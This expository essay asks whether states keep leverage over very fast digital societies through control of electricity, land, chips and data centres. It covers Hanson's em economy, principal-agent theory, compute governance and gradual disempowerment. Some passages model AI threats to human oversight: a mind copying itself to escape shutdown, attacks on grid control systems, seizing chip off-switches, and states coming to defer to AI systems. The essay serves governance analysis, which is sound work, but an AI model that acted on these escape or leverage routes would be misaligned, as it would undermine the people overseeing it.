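# State control of land, energy, data centers and chips as leverage over fast digital societies

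## What slow states and fast digital societies are, and what the dispute is about

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an artificial intelligence or a working copy of a human brain. A digital society is a community of such minds that lives mostly by its own private rules. If its members thought hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, the states around it would be slow states. Their legislatures, courts and officials would still work at human speed, and a bill might be out of date before it passed. But software needs computers and a supply of electricity, and both are on land inside some state's territory. The dispute is over how much leverage this gives the slow state, meaning how far it can change what the digital society does by being able to help or harm it.

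No digital society exists. Arguments about one rest on theory, and on analogies with industries and data centers that do exist.

### Hanson's scenario

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of such a society in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book assumes one new technology, whole brain emulation, and applies ordinary economics, physics and sociology to it. Someone scans a human brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then builds a computer model that processes signals the same way. Hanson calls the result an "em". It would remember the original person's life, and it could talk and hold a job. Anyone with an em's file and enough hardware could copy it.

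The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, and "simulation" for one that merely matches the brain's outputs. A chatbot trained on somebody's diary would not count as an emulation.

The speed-up is how many times faster than a human a digital mind thinks. Hanson considers ems from a million times slower than a person to a million times faster, and assumes that running cost is proportional to speed throughout that range. An em at a speed-up of 1,000 therefore costs as much to run as a thousand ems at human speed. A megawatt powers the same amount of thinking either way, but the thinking is finished sooner at the higher speed-up. The first ems would run at about human speed. According to the book's chapter *Variations*, most would move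 early to a common speed-up within a factor of four of 1,000 (250 to 4,000).

Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month, while today's world economy takes about fifteen years. He argues that today's economies cannot multiply skilled labor quickly, so each extra machine adds less than the last. Ems remove that limit because their workforce grows as fast as factories make computers. He also expects most ems to live in a few very dense cities, because they gain from being close together and can meet without traffic. Distance matters more to a fast mind. Light in optical fiber travels roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, which a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human experiences as a second, so it waits a minute for a reply from 6,000 kilometers away. The whole era might last a year or two by the calendar but feel like millennia to the ems.

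Hanson makes modest claims for his analysis. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a mostly admiring blog essay, quotes him as expecting it to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% without that condition. The reviewer doubts that ems will come first, because engineers have usually built a machine by some other route before they understood the biological version. Aircraft, for example, do not flap their wings. This objection matters less here than it does for the book, because AIs need electricity and chips as much as ems do. The question about states therefore still applies if the fast minds turn out to be AIs. However, anything Hanson infers from ems being psychologically human would not carry over.

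Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in a whole brain, in any organism. Some simulations approach the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and have very little data to constrain them. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by one of the same report's writers, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both call a human emulation likely within a few decades. Such dates seem uncertain, because even nearer-term estimates differ. The McGovern Institute at MIT gives 10 to 15 years for a wiring map of the mouse brain, while the Asimov Press essay describes a possible path to one in about five. Stanford scientists plan to spend five years just gathering data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims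 to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether the project is feasible.

### Calendar time and subjective time

Subjective time is time as a digital mind experiences it, and it equals calendar time multiplied by the mind's speed-up. The table converts some intervals that matter to governments and builders into subjective time, across the range of speed-ups Hanson considers likely.

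| Calendar interval | Speed-up 250 | Speed-up 1,000 | Speed-up 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 days | 42 days | 167 days |
| One day | 8 months | 2.7 years | 11 years |
| One week | 5 years | 19 years | 77 years |
| A 30-day notice | 21 years | 82 years | 329 years |
| An annual budget | 250 years | 1,000 years | 4,000 years |
| A four-year chip-factory build | 1,000 years | 4,000 years | 16,000 years |

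For members of a digital society that runs 1,000 times faster than human society, waiting a week for a court to schedule a hearing takes 19 years of experienced time, and a ministry that gives 30 days' notice of a new rule gives them about 82 years to prepare.

The last row shows a disadvantage of speed. Concrete sets at the same rate however fast the client thinks, so fast minds who want a new chip factory must wait 4,000 years of their own time for it. Robot bodies would not help much, since Hanson calculates that a body that feels natural at this speed would be two millimeters tall.

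Four years is a round figure for building a chip factory today, and it is hard to reconcile with Hanson's growth rate. He bases his case for fast doubling partly on an estimate, quoted by Slate Star Codex, that today's factories and machine shops need one to three months to produce machines equal to the ones they contain. If chip factories still took four years, the era would be over before the first new one opened. So either em builders would build them many times faster than anyone does now, or the economy would double far more slowly than once a month. The slower case is better for slow states, because whoever controlled the existing chips and factories would control something nobody could soon replace.

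Converting calendar time into subjective time works only for minds that are running. Suppose a state carries out a cut-off, a deliberate denial of something the digital society physically needs, by turning off the electricity for a week. The minds that ran on it experience nothing during that week, provided someone has stored their files safely. When they restart, they have lost 19 years of work, and any rivals who kept running are 19 years ahead. They live through the long subjective years during the notice period before the cut-off, when they can still do something about it.

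### The physical inputs

Even an em who never leaves virtual reality exists only as long as somebody pays for its hardware and the supporting infrastructure. In Hanson's cities, racks of computers fill about half the volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest.

| Input | What it does | What happens first if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Provides the site, with access to grid, water and roads | Expansion stops; existing sites run on until someone evicts them |
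| Electricity | Powers every step of computation | Minds stop when batteries and generators run out |
| Cooling | Carries off the heat that the chips give out | Chips slow down, then shut off to protect themselves |
| Buildings | Hold the racks and keep out weather and intruders | The affected site stops |
| Chips | Do the computing and hold the minds' working memory | Nothing at once; growth ends, and broken parts stay broken |
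| Network links | Carry talk, trade and copies of minds between sites | Minds keep running but can neither trade nor move |

The inputs differ most in how quickly their loss is felt. Cutting off electricity or cooling has an effect within minutes or hours, which makes it suitable as a threat but hard to use in moderation. Refusing to sell chips does harm over years, so the other side has time to find another seller.

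Land, energy, data centers and chips are also needed together. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on what control over AI systems requires, argues that nobody can move computing from place to place without regard to power, cooling, delay and reliability, and that a region short of grid capacity or water faces a barrier however good its software. A state that controls one scarce input may therefore have leverage over the use of all the others, though today different states and firms control different inputs.

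### Title, jurisdiction and operational control

A state can "control" a data center in several senses. For example, a foreign firm may own a data center in a host state while engineers in a third country run it remotely.

The firm has title, meaning it owns the building and the machines and may sell them. The host state has jurisdiction, or legal power over the place, under the territorial principle. The firm's home state also has jurisdiction, because the nationality principle lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, add that the users' governments may also assert claims, and that whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. The engineers have operational control, so they can switch the machines on and off and decide what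 runs on them.

The arrangement is common. Across 775 data center projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate about 48% by investment value. The figure is rough because it includes planned projects and because they could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. It still supports the warning in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) that judging sovereignty by where data is stored can overstate it.

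The host state can send police to a data center and order the grid company to cut its power. This gives the state a crude form of operational control, limited to turning the machines off. It cannot log in, see which tenants occupy which racks, shut down one tenant and spare the rest, or restart the machines on its own terms. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* treats this finer control as necessary for sovereignty, which it equates with being able to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act on them. With a digital society, the state would probably fall further short of that standard, because the remote engineers would themselves be digital minds, quite possibly members of the society that the state wants to restrain.

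### Formal and real authority

A state could have full legal power and still decide very little. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled how this happens inside firms. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model, real authority goes to whoever has the information.

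A boss (the "principal") and a subordinate (the "agent") must pick one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns the payoffs with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. Her favorite project is worth B to her. His favorite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. If she is informed, she picks her own favorite. If she is not, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, since some of the other projects would do real damage and she cannot tell which. Leaving out the cost of her investigations, she can expect

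E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

In an illustrative case, an overloaded ministry investigates 5% of matters (E = 0.05), the other side understands 90% of them (e = 0.9), and their interests agree moderately well (α = 0.6). The ministry then decides 5% of matters on its own judgment and approves the other side's choice in 85.5%. In the rest, neither side knows enough to act. The ministry's expected payoff is 0.56B, compared with 0.05B if it refused everything it had not investigated. Rubber-stamping is therefore the sensible policy here, and it doesn't require anyone to break a rule or seize anything.

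Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority from a boss to subordinates, and a slow state facing a digital society would meet several of them at once. One is overload, and another is urgency, because a boss spends less time checking a project with a shorter useful life. If the digital society runs 1,000 times faster than the state, a proposal that is good for one subjective year expires in under nine hours of the state's time. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's also does better to withhold information that would help the boss overrule him.

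One variant of the model, "contingent delegation", resembles a cut-off. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only at a large loss to herself. She does so only when she stands to recover more than she would lose by stopping him. The model's political example is impeachment. A state would be in the principal's position if it let a digital society run itself but kept the ability to cut off its electricity. Much of the dispute is about how much the state would lose by doing so.

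The result fits this case imperfectly because it requires α to be above zero, meaning that the agent's choices do the principal some good on average. Nobody hires a digital society, and nothing guarantees that its proposals would be good for a neighboring state. Officials who expected unread proposals to be harmful would do better to refuse them, and the state would lose little by refusing as long as it could manage without an answer.

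### The positions and where they part

Those who stress physical control hold that a state able to cut off power, chips or network access keeps final control, because digital minds can't run without working machines, however fast they think. Those who stress dependence hold that the state would come to rely on the fast economy for revenue, services and advice, and so could not in practice use its right to cut that economy off. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes the end point as one where elections continue but governments are powerless to change the systems they defer to. A third position, close to Hanson's own, is that slow parties do better by owning scarce inputs and living on the returns than by threatening to withhold them.

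Much of the disagreement is over which side would be hurt more if they failed to reach an agreement. Each side's outside option is what it would have without an agreement, and a side's threats are effective when the other side's outside option is worse than its own. The digital society's outside option depends on whether it could move to another state or supply itself. The state's depends on how much of ordinary life relies on the fast economy, which could change quickly. An economy that starts at 1% of the size of its host's and doubles every month overtakes it in under seven months, so a state might begin a parliamentary session in the stronger bargaining position and lose it before the session ends.

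They also disagree about whether anyone would believe the threat. Officials who threaten a cut-off must be willing to carry it out even after the threat has failed, when doing so would only damage both sides. And any warning long enough for a legislature to debate would give a fast digital society generations to prepare.

The dispute is partly about what power means. A state that can halt a digital society but cannot write or even understand its rules has little more than a veto. That may be enough for people who worry mainly about catastrophe, since a veto would let the state stop one. It offers much less to people who expect a government to set the terms on which its neighbors live and trade. It may hardly matter to an owner collecting rent, as long as the rent arrives and the courts that protect it stay open.

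## The case that physical control keeps states powerful

In November 2021 the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that "physical space is essential; digital space is optional." He was answering Ian Bremmer, a political analyst who saw big technology companies becoming powers in their own right. Bremmer's *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* contrasts them with banks and oil companies, which exist in physical space, where states can regulate them. Clifford's *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains* quotes Walt and adds that somebody has to make semiconductors somewhere, and that states have so far controlled who gets them.

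Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints part of Walt's essay. He argues that companies have limited liability and legal personhood because governments granted them. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force, and in nearly every country citizens will fight when their state tells them to.

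Drezner made a similar criticism a year later in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, using examples from that year's news. China's government prevented the sale of TikTok to an American firm, and an insider told reporters that the government would rather let the company die. The United States restricted dealings in chips with China even though the order hurt Apple and Intel. Elon Musk bought Twitter and did not object when a European commissioner reminded him that European rules would apply to it. In reply to Marxists, who speak of the state's structural dependence on capital, Drezner argues that capital depends on the state at least as often. Bremmer has since moved partway toward Drezner's position. His later view, published in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, is that technology firms can no longer stay out of political conflicts, although he adds that some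 of their leaders have tried to take over the American state instead.

TikTok, Twitter and Apple are looser analogies than they look. A government could take away their users or buyers, but a digital society that traded mainly with itself would have fewer outside customers to lose. Huawei is a closer analogy because a state withheld a physical input from it.

### Governing through intermediaries

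A state can put pressure on the people who run a distant network through the companies they rely on, even if it can't reach those people directly. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued this in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), against the hope that the internet would escape national law. In *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, a review of the book, Gannon explains that cable owners, internet providers and credit card companies stand between anyone who publishes a web page and anyone who reads it. Many of these have staff and equipment that a government can reach.

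The book's example is SeaLand, a former offshore platform whose operators offered web hosting outside any jurisdiction. They still needed card companies to take payments, telephone and satellite companies to carry the data, and internet providers to deliver it. For a digital society, the equivalents would be the grid company, the water supplier and the firms that bring spare parts. A state can put pressure on it through these intermediaries as long as they fear the state more than they fear losing the customer. This works less well if digital minds run the grid company too.

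A state may also need information before it can enforce its laws on a network. In 2000 a French anti-racism league and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo over auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo had assets in France, but it argued that it could not tell where its visitors were and so would have to obey every country's laws at once. The court ruled against Yahoo only after the plaintiffs showed that new technology could locate users.

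Jon Postel, an engineer who had long helped run the list that turns website names into numerical addresses, once tried to take it out of government hands by telling most of its administrators to copy it from his own server. The standoff lasted about a week and ended when senior White House officials threatened him with serious legal consequences. Postel had operational control, but officials could find and arrest him. If he had been a digital mind with copies in several places, they could have threatened only the machines it ran on.

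Goldsmith and Wu admit that such control is imperfect. Some Chinese users get around their government's filters, but these still put any democratic movement at a serious disadvantage. This argument works well when the aim is to influence what most people do, but it is weaker when a single evasion defeats the aim, as it might if one dangerous mind escaped a shutdown and copied itself.

Later events mostly support the two professors' argument. Goldsmith (2018), in *The Failure of Internet Freedom*, describes how the American campaign for an internet without regulation or censorship failed. Simmons and Hulvey (2023), in *Cyberborders*, describe how states have put borders online with laws and network architecture that filter what comes in. Woods, in *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*, argues that firms resist some states on some issues when it benefits them, but must eventually comply or leave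 the market. If a firm keeps resisting, a government can arrest employees, search offices or slow a service down. Woods adds that a few large firms can be easier to govern than many small ones, because officials deal repeatedly with the same professional lawyers and bookkeepers.

Woods expects states to win over the long run, but he concedes that firms keep making money while a government gathers the political will to act. If a digital society runs 1,000 times faster than humans, a government that takes two years to act gives it 2,000 subjective years to prepare. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth interprets today's export controls and platform bans as a response to the power that a handful of firms hold over AI's critical inputs. On that reading, states assert physical control because they have found that they depend on those firms.

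### The argument in steps

Without the companies and the court cases, the argument is short:

1. A digital society cannot run without physical inputs.
2. These inputs are in territory where some state commands superior force.
3. If the society loses them, its minds stop, and so does everything they do.
4. So the state can stop the society whatever the society decides. It holds a veto.

The argument is strong partly because it depends on few assumptions. It holds however clever or rich the digital minds are, and however far their law has developed beyond the state's, because they still need someone to deliver electricity. The state also doesn't have to understand what it is switching off. In Aghion and Tirole's model, better information gives a subordinate real authority, but it doesn't help a mind that has no power supply.

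This argument could still fail in several ways. "Superior force" has to mean force that the state can actually direct, which might exclude an army whose communications and supplies ran on the digital society's software. The society might also attack the grid's control systems before the police arrived. If the society has machines in ten countries, no single government can stop all of it, so the ten would have to act together. The argument also leaves open whether the society could move or supply itself, and whether anyone would believe the state's threat. It establishes that a state *can* stop the society, but the state may have good reasons never to do so.

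### Two arguments from speed

Fast thinking might seem to weaken the argument, since a society under threat could design its way out in an afternoon. The reply is that design is only part of getting anything built. Let p be the share of a project's duration that consists of physical work, and s the speed-up. If only the thinking goes faster, the project takes

p + (1 − p)/s

of its original duration. Suppose a chip factory takes four years, of which three go on pouring concrete and on installing and testing machines, and one on design and negotiation. At a speed-up of 1,000 the year of thinking shrinks to about nine hours. The factory still takes three years, so a thousandfold increase in speed has saved a quarter of the time. A society that loses its electricity this week cannot wait for a power station of its own.

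Carl Shulman gives the best reason to doubt this. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that construction grows with the workforce that does it. Ten times as many robots can build ten times as many power plants, and places such as China and Dubai already build cities very quickly where the rules allow it and the payoff is high. This argument is about total output, since ten crews can build ten factories in three years but can't build one factory in a tenth of the time. However, the interview's introduction also suggests that a machine economy might copy all its parts every few months, and if that is right, p itself would fall sharply. Slow construction therefore protects the state most before the digital society has a large robot industry, though even afterwards the robots and their factories would be on somebody's land.

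The second argument is that fast societies are easy to find because they use a lot of power in a small area. Shulman guesses that one H100, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, may do roughly as much computing as a human brain. Eight of them in a standard cabinet draw 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts each. If running cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, a society of only 1,000 minds running at 1,000 times human speed would need a million chips and 1.3 gigawatts, not counting cooling. That is about as much power as thirteen 100-megawatt data centers use, each large by today's standards.

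The estimate depends heavily on hardware efficiency. A human brain runs on 20 watts. If chips were as efficient, the same village would need 20 megawatts, and its owners might hide it inside an ordinary industrial plant. A city of a million such minds would still need 20 gigawatts, which nobody could hide, because all of that electricity becomes heat.

Running minds faster does not by itself increase the energy needed for a given amount of thinking, but it does draw them closer together, as in Hanson's dense cities. Two minds sped up 1,000 times must be within about 100 kilometers of each other by optical fiber if a question and its answer are to spend no more than one subjective second in transit. At a speed-up of 4,000, the limit is 25 kilometers. A society whose members want to converse at an ordinary pace would therefore crowd into a region that one police force can reach and that may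 depend on one grid. They could spread out for safety, but they would then wait longer for each other's replies.

### What makes hardware governable

Software is easy to copy and hard to track, so a state that wants to govern AI has good reason to start with the hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties that make computing hardware easier to govern than data or algorithms: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They were writing about companies that develop AI, so each property needs to be checked again for a digital society.

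Hardware is *detectable* because large-scale computing needs so much of it in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building, a cooling system, permits and a grid connection. Satellite pictures show most such sites, though an owner could put one underground at extra cost. The hardware of any sizable digital society would also be detectable, at least until hardware became far more efficient. A government could find the machines this way, but it would learn very little about who lives on them. Even today, most large data centers hold general-purpose computers and look much the same from above.

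*Excludable* means that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one user's work also can't do another's at the same time, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. Fast minds would not change this. But whoever possesses the chips has the power to exclude, and a state gets that power only when its officers are inside the data center or at the substation. Shutting a mind out of one data center also doesn't get rid of it if someone has a copy of its file and spare chips to run it.

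Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, which makes computing *quantifiable* in a way that human talent is not. In a digital society the count would still be accurate, but the same amount of computing would come to support more ability. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. Minds that did research at a thousand times human speed would probably make this happen faster, although their experiments would still need chips. A limit of 100 megawatts that seemed strict when a parliament passed it might be loose by the time it took effect.

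The *concentrated supply chain* seems the least likely of the four to last. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. Sastry and colleagues say this concentration could change, and they warn that denying chips to a country gives it a reason to build a separate supply chain. An economy growing at anything like Hanson's rate would have to build its own chip factories. Here too, the early period favors states, chiefly the few where these companies operate.

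### Can a veto steer?

Even if physical control does give states a veto, a veto may be a poor way to govern. Suppose a state objects to how a digital society's private courts treat debtors. Turning off every mind in the territory would be far out of proportion, and both sides know it, so a state that can only shut everything down cannot use that power to choose between two bankruptcy rules.

Defenders of the veto reply that a state can divide it into smaller powers, each attached to a rule. Governments already do this with other industries. For example, they license restaurant kitchens and close the ones that fail inspection, but they seldom threaten to close every restaurant. Each smaller power works only if the state has certain information.

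| Instrument | The rule | What the state must know |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | No site or chip may run without a current permit, and permits carry conditions | Who holds each chip, and whether the holder has met the conditions |
| Metering | A site may use only so much electricity or computing | How much each site uses, including power it generates itself |
| Tax | Each unit costs extra, and some uses may cost more than others | Amounts, and also the uses if rates differ |
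| Inspection | Operators must keep records and let officials check them | What is running, or a sample that officials can understand |

A state could begin with a registry in which chip makers and sellers report every transfer. Sastry and colleagues think secret production would be hard because advanced chips are so difficult to make, a safeguard that would disappear if the digital society ran its own factories. They also describe licensing each chip through a digitally signed certificate held on a small processor inside it. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if it expired. A slow government's delays would then no longer help the digital society, as they do when officials must act to shut something off.

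However, a ministry that had to renew millions of certificates would automate the job, and would then be approving applications that nobody had read. Sastry and colleagues call the technology unproven and warn that criminals or misaligned AI systems could seize the off switch. A government could also abuse it, and in a digital society that would give it power over the lives of minds. One safeguard they discuss is to require signatures from several parties, much as nuclear weapons have locks that need more than one person to open, though this would give each signatory a veto.

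*Metering.* A cap on electricity is the easiest rule to check, because the grid company already has a meter at the gate. What it limits is total thinking. If a mind at human speed needs w watts and the state allows P watts, then the number of minds N and their speed-up s must satisfy

N × s ≤ P/w.

With 1.3 gigawatts of power and 1.3 kilowatts per mind at human speed, the number of minds multiplied by their speed-up is a million. The society could run 1,000 minds at a speed-up of 1,000, 250 at 4,000, or a million at human speed. The state sets this total but doesn't control how the society divides it, so it would need a different rule to limit speed. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that communicate freely only within a group of approved size, as a way to stop developers from assembling huge clusters. If a fast mind needs many linked chips, the same restriction would also limit speed.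 A state that could reduce its neighbors' speed-up to ten would solve much of its problem without having to read their laws.

A tax lets the society decide which activities to give up, and the state raises money from the ones that remain. But a flat tax can end harmless activities while harmful ones continue. If a harmless use of computing earns $80 per megawatt-hour above its costs and a harmful one earns $300, a tax of $100 per megawatt-hour ends only the harmless one. Quotas have a related weakness. Sastry and colleagues note that a cap on chip production would not let a government choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. They suggest that a public reserve could buy up the chips and lease them selectively. Selective leasing, like a tax with different rates, would require the state to know who was doing what.

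*Inspection.* The hardest part for the state is finding out what the chips are being used for. The instructions that reach a chip are so basic that they reveal little about their purpose. Operators can report how much computing each customer uses, and patterns of network traffic can help to distinguish training an AI model from everyday use of it. Sastry and colleagues also describe cryptographic logs that would let a developer prove what it had run without disclosing everything. In a digital society the workload would be somebody's thoughts, so a full inspection would be an extreme invasion of privacy. It would also be a huge task, because a mind sped up 1,000 times does 2.7 years of thinking in a day.

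Inspectors could check a random sample instead. If they examine a fraction q of cases and a violation gains the offender g, then a penalty F deters it when

q × F > g.

If inspectors check one case in a hundred, the penalty must be more than a hundred times the gain to deter violations. A state that controls the electricity can impose penalties of that size in small units, such as cutting one site's power for a day. But it can't punish a violation that its inspectors wouldn't recognize even when examining it.

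A lack of information therefore limits a state's ability to steer a digital society more than a lack of force does, and how much information the state needs depends on what it wants. A licence might require the society to pay any damages that a human court awards to a human, and officials could enforce that by checking whether the money had arrived. Enforcing a condition that the society treat its own debtors fairly would require officials to read its contracts, follow its trials and keep track of rules that might change within hours.

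## The case that economic dependence leaves states sovereign in name only

A government may be able to switch off a digital society but depend on it too heavily to do so. People who stress this dependence accept that digital minds need electricity, but they ask what the state would lose by cutting it off, and how fear of that loss would shape policy long before anyone made a threat.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this argument at length, starting with why states serve their populations at all. One reason is that people vote and protest. Another is that states need people to pay taxes, work and serve as soldiers, and because no government can coerce everyone all the time, it needs most of them to comply willingly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need may do more than elections to keep governments attentive. This need is easy to overlook because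 nobody has seen a state without it.

If AI systems supplied a government's revenue, administration and force, it would need much less human cooperation. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. The paper describes countries where "nominally humans hold sovereignty" and people still vote, but neither voters nor politicians have much influence on large decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, humans would keep formal authority but lose real authority. This can happen without anyone planning it, because ministries, companies and voters each choose what works better at the time.

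Kulveit and colleagues write about citizens losing influence over their own state, so applying their argument to a digital society takes one more step. If governments answer to whoever they depend on, a government that depended on a digital society would answer to that society. The government might come to depend on it for revenue, for services and defence, or for advice and enforcement, and rivalry with other states could deepen each kind of dependence.

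### Revenue

A rentier state is a country whose government lives mainly on income such as oil money and has little need to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues explain that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that a government with money to hand out can keep the elite and the army loyal. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect advanced AI to have a similar effect. Powerful actors would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, because their wealth would no longer come from human work.

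A government that relied on taxes from digital minds would need its own citizens less, but a digital society, unlike an oil field, could make demands of the government that taxes it.

The change could be quick. As an illustration, suppose that a digital sector supplies 10% of a state's tax base and doubles every month, while the rest of the base stays constant. After n months the sector's share is

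10 × 2ⁿ / (90 + 10 × 2ⁿ).

| Months | Digital sector | Rest of the tax base | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| 2 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 4 | 160 | 90 | 64% |
| 5 | 320 | 90 | 78% |
| 6 | 640 | 90 | 88% |

The table shows what would follow from monthly doubling, which is Hanson's estimate for an em economy, and is not a forecast. If digital minds took over human jobs, the rest of the tax base might shrink, which would push the share even higher. The table also assumes that the state can find the income it wants to tax. If officials couldn't follow the society's accounts, the state could tax electricity at the meter instead.

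The 88% overstates the state's dependence in one respect. After six months the rest of the economy still provides a tax base of 90, so a government that shut down the digital sector would have only 10% less to tax than at the start. The harm would depend on how much spending it had promised in the meantime. Suppose the tax rate stays the same, so revenue moves with the base. If spending had stayed at 100, the shutdown would leave a gap of 10% of the budget. If the government had spent a tenth of the new revenue, its budget would be 163 and the gap 45%. If it had spent all of the new revenue, the gap would be 88%.

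Slow budgeting might therefore protect a slow state for a while, since a legislature that votes on spending once a year can hardly commit seven times its old revenue in six months. A government could also put the new money in a fund. But voters would ask for lower taxes on wages, and lenders would lend against the expected income. People who had lost their jobs to digital minds would need support that only the new revenue could pay for. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this last case in particular, because redistribution makes citizens depend on the state for their income when the state has less reason than before to answer to them.

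### Investment that falls without a conspiracy

A government might leave the power on but pass a law that the digital society dislikes. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described how business can punish such a law without anyone deciding to. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out the theory from Lindblom's book *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms make most of the decisions that determine jobs, prices and growth. A government can't order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. High unemployment can bring a government down, so officials pay attention to what business needs. In Lindblom's words, an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to do this, because he only has to understand his job. Businesses don't always get their way, but when they get too little, Lindblom expects "recession or stagnation".

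Lindblom returned to the subject in a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) summarizes it with the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Unemployment rises and capital leaves the country, so no party with a chance of governing proposes such an increase. On Farrelly's reading, the market "represses (but does not completely stop) change". Each firm considers only its own expected profit, and the punishment for the policy is the sum of their separate decisions.

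Blokland's modern example is the car maker Tesla, which ministers in the German state of Brandenburg courted eagerly. Officials still had to follow procedures that Tesla complained about, and environmental tests and objections from local groups helped delay the factory's opening from the planned date of July 2021 to March 2022.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test the theory that governments have to protect the owners of wealth. They conclude that the theory is false in a static sense, because with suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. It may be true in a dynamic sense, because a policy that does not harm investment once in force can reduce it while people are still waiting for the policy to start.

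A tax on what owners consume, with reinvested profits exempt, shows how both can hold. (The sums here are a simplified illustration and not the model itself.) An owner with one unit of profit can consume it now or invest it at a return r and consume the proceeds later. If a tax at rate t is already in force and will stay, she compares

1 − t now with (1 − t)(1 + r) later.

The tax reduces both amounts in the same proportion, so investing is as attractive as it was before, and the state collects money every time owners spend. But if the legislature is still debating the tax, she compares

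1 now with (1 − t)(1 + r) later.

With a return of 10% and an expected tax of 30%, the later amount is 0.77. She is better off spending the money before the law passes.

This answers part of Lindblom's argument by showing that investors need not punish redistribution forever, if the state chooses the right tax and gets through the period before it takes effect. It helps less with rules that lower the return on investment itself. A limit on speed-up or on the number of chips might make investment less profitable for as long as it lasted, even if reinvested profits were exempt from tax. The simple version also assumes that owners cannot avoid the tax by spending their money abroad.

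If a slow state debates a tax for a month, owners running 1,000 times faster have 82 subjective years to rearrange their affairs. But very fast growth gives them a reason to keep investing rather than spend their capital before the tax takes effect. If capital doubles every month, an owner who invests for one month and then pays a 30% tax has 1.4 units for each one she could have spent at the start. Spending first would leave her with more only if the tax exceeded 50%.

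This reassures the state only if the owners measure returns in calendar time. For a mind sped up 1,000 times, an investment that doubles in a month returns about 0.85% per subjective year, and the expected tax cuts that to about 0.4%. Human shareholders would probably keep investing through the debate. Digital owners with ordinary human impatience might not, though they would find even the untaxed return poor. A government could avoid the problem by backdating the tax to the day it was announced, but owners would then expect it to backdate later taxes too.

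### Services and defence

Bremmer's thesis of a "technopolar" world concerns a more direct kind of dependence. *Technopolarity* (2023), published by Eurasia Group, the consultancy he founded, defines this as an emerging order in which the largest technology companies rival states as the main players in international affairs. In its account, these companies have an advantage because they set the rules in digital space, where people spend more and more of their lives, and provide a growing share of the infrastructure that economies need, such as cloud computing, payment systems and telecommunications.

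Walt's remark that digital space is optional is an answer to the claim about digital space, but not to the one about infrastructure. Payments and hospital records are part of physical life, and a government that shut off the data centers behind them would deprive its own population of both.

In his later essay for GZERO Media, Bremmer gives a military example. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied Starlink satellite terminals that kept the country online. Months later, by Bremmer's account, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. A private owner was able to limit the military operations of a state at war by leaving a service switched off.

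As part of a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic, Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines a few companies controlling the AI systems that a whole economy uses. They could deny a country access to those systems, which he compares to a national strike. A digital society with the same control could threaten to cut off a state's services, much as a state could threaten to cut off the society's electricity.

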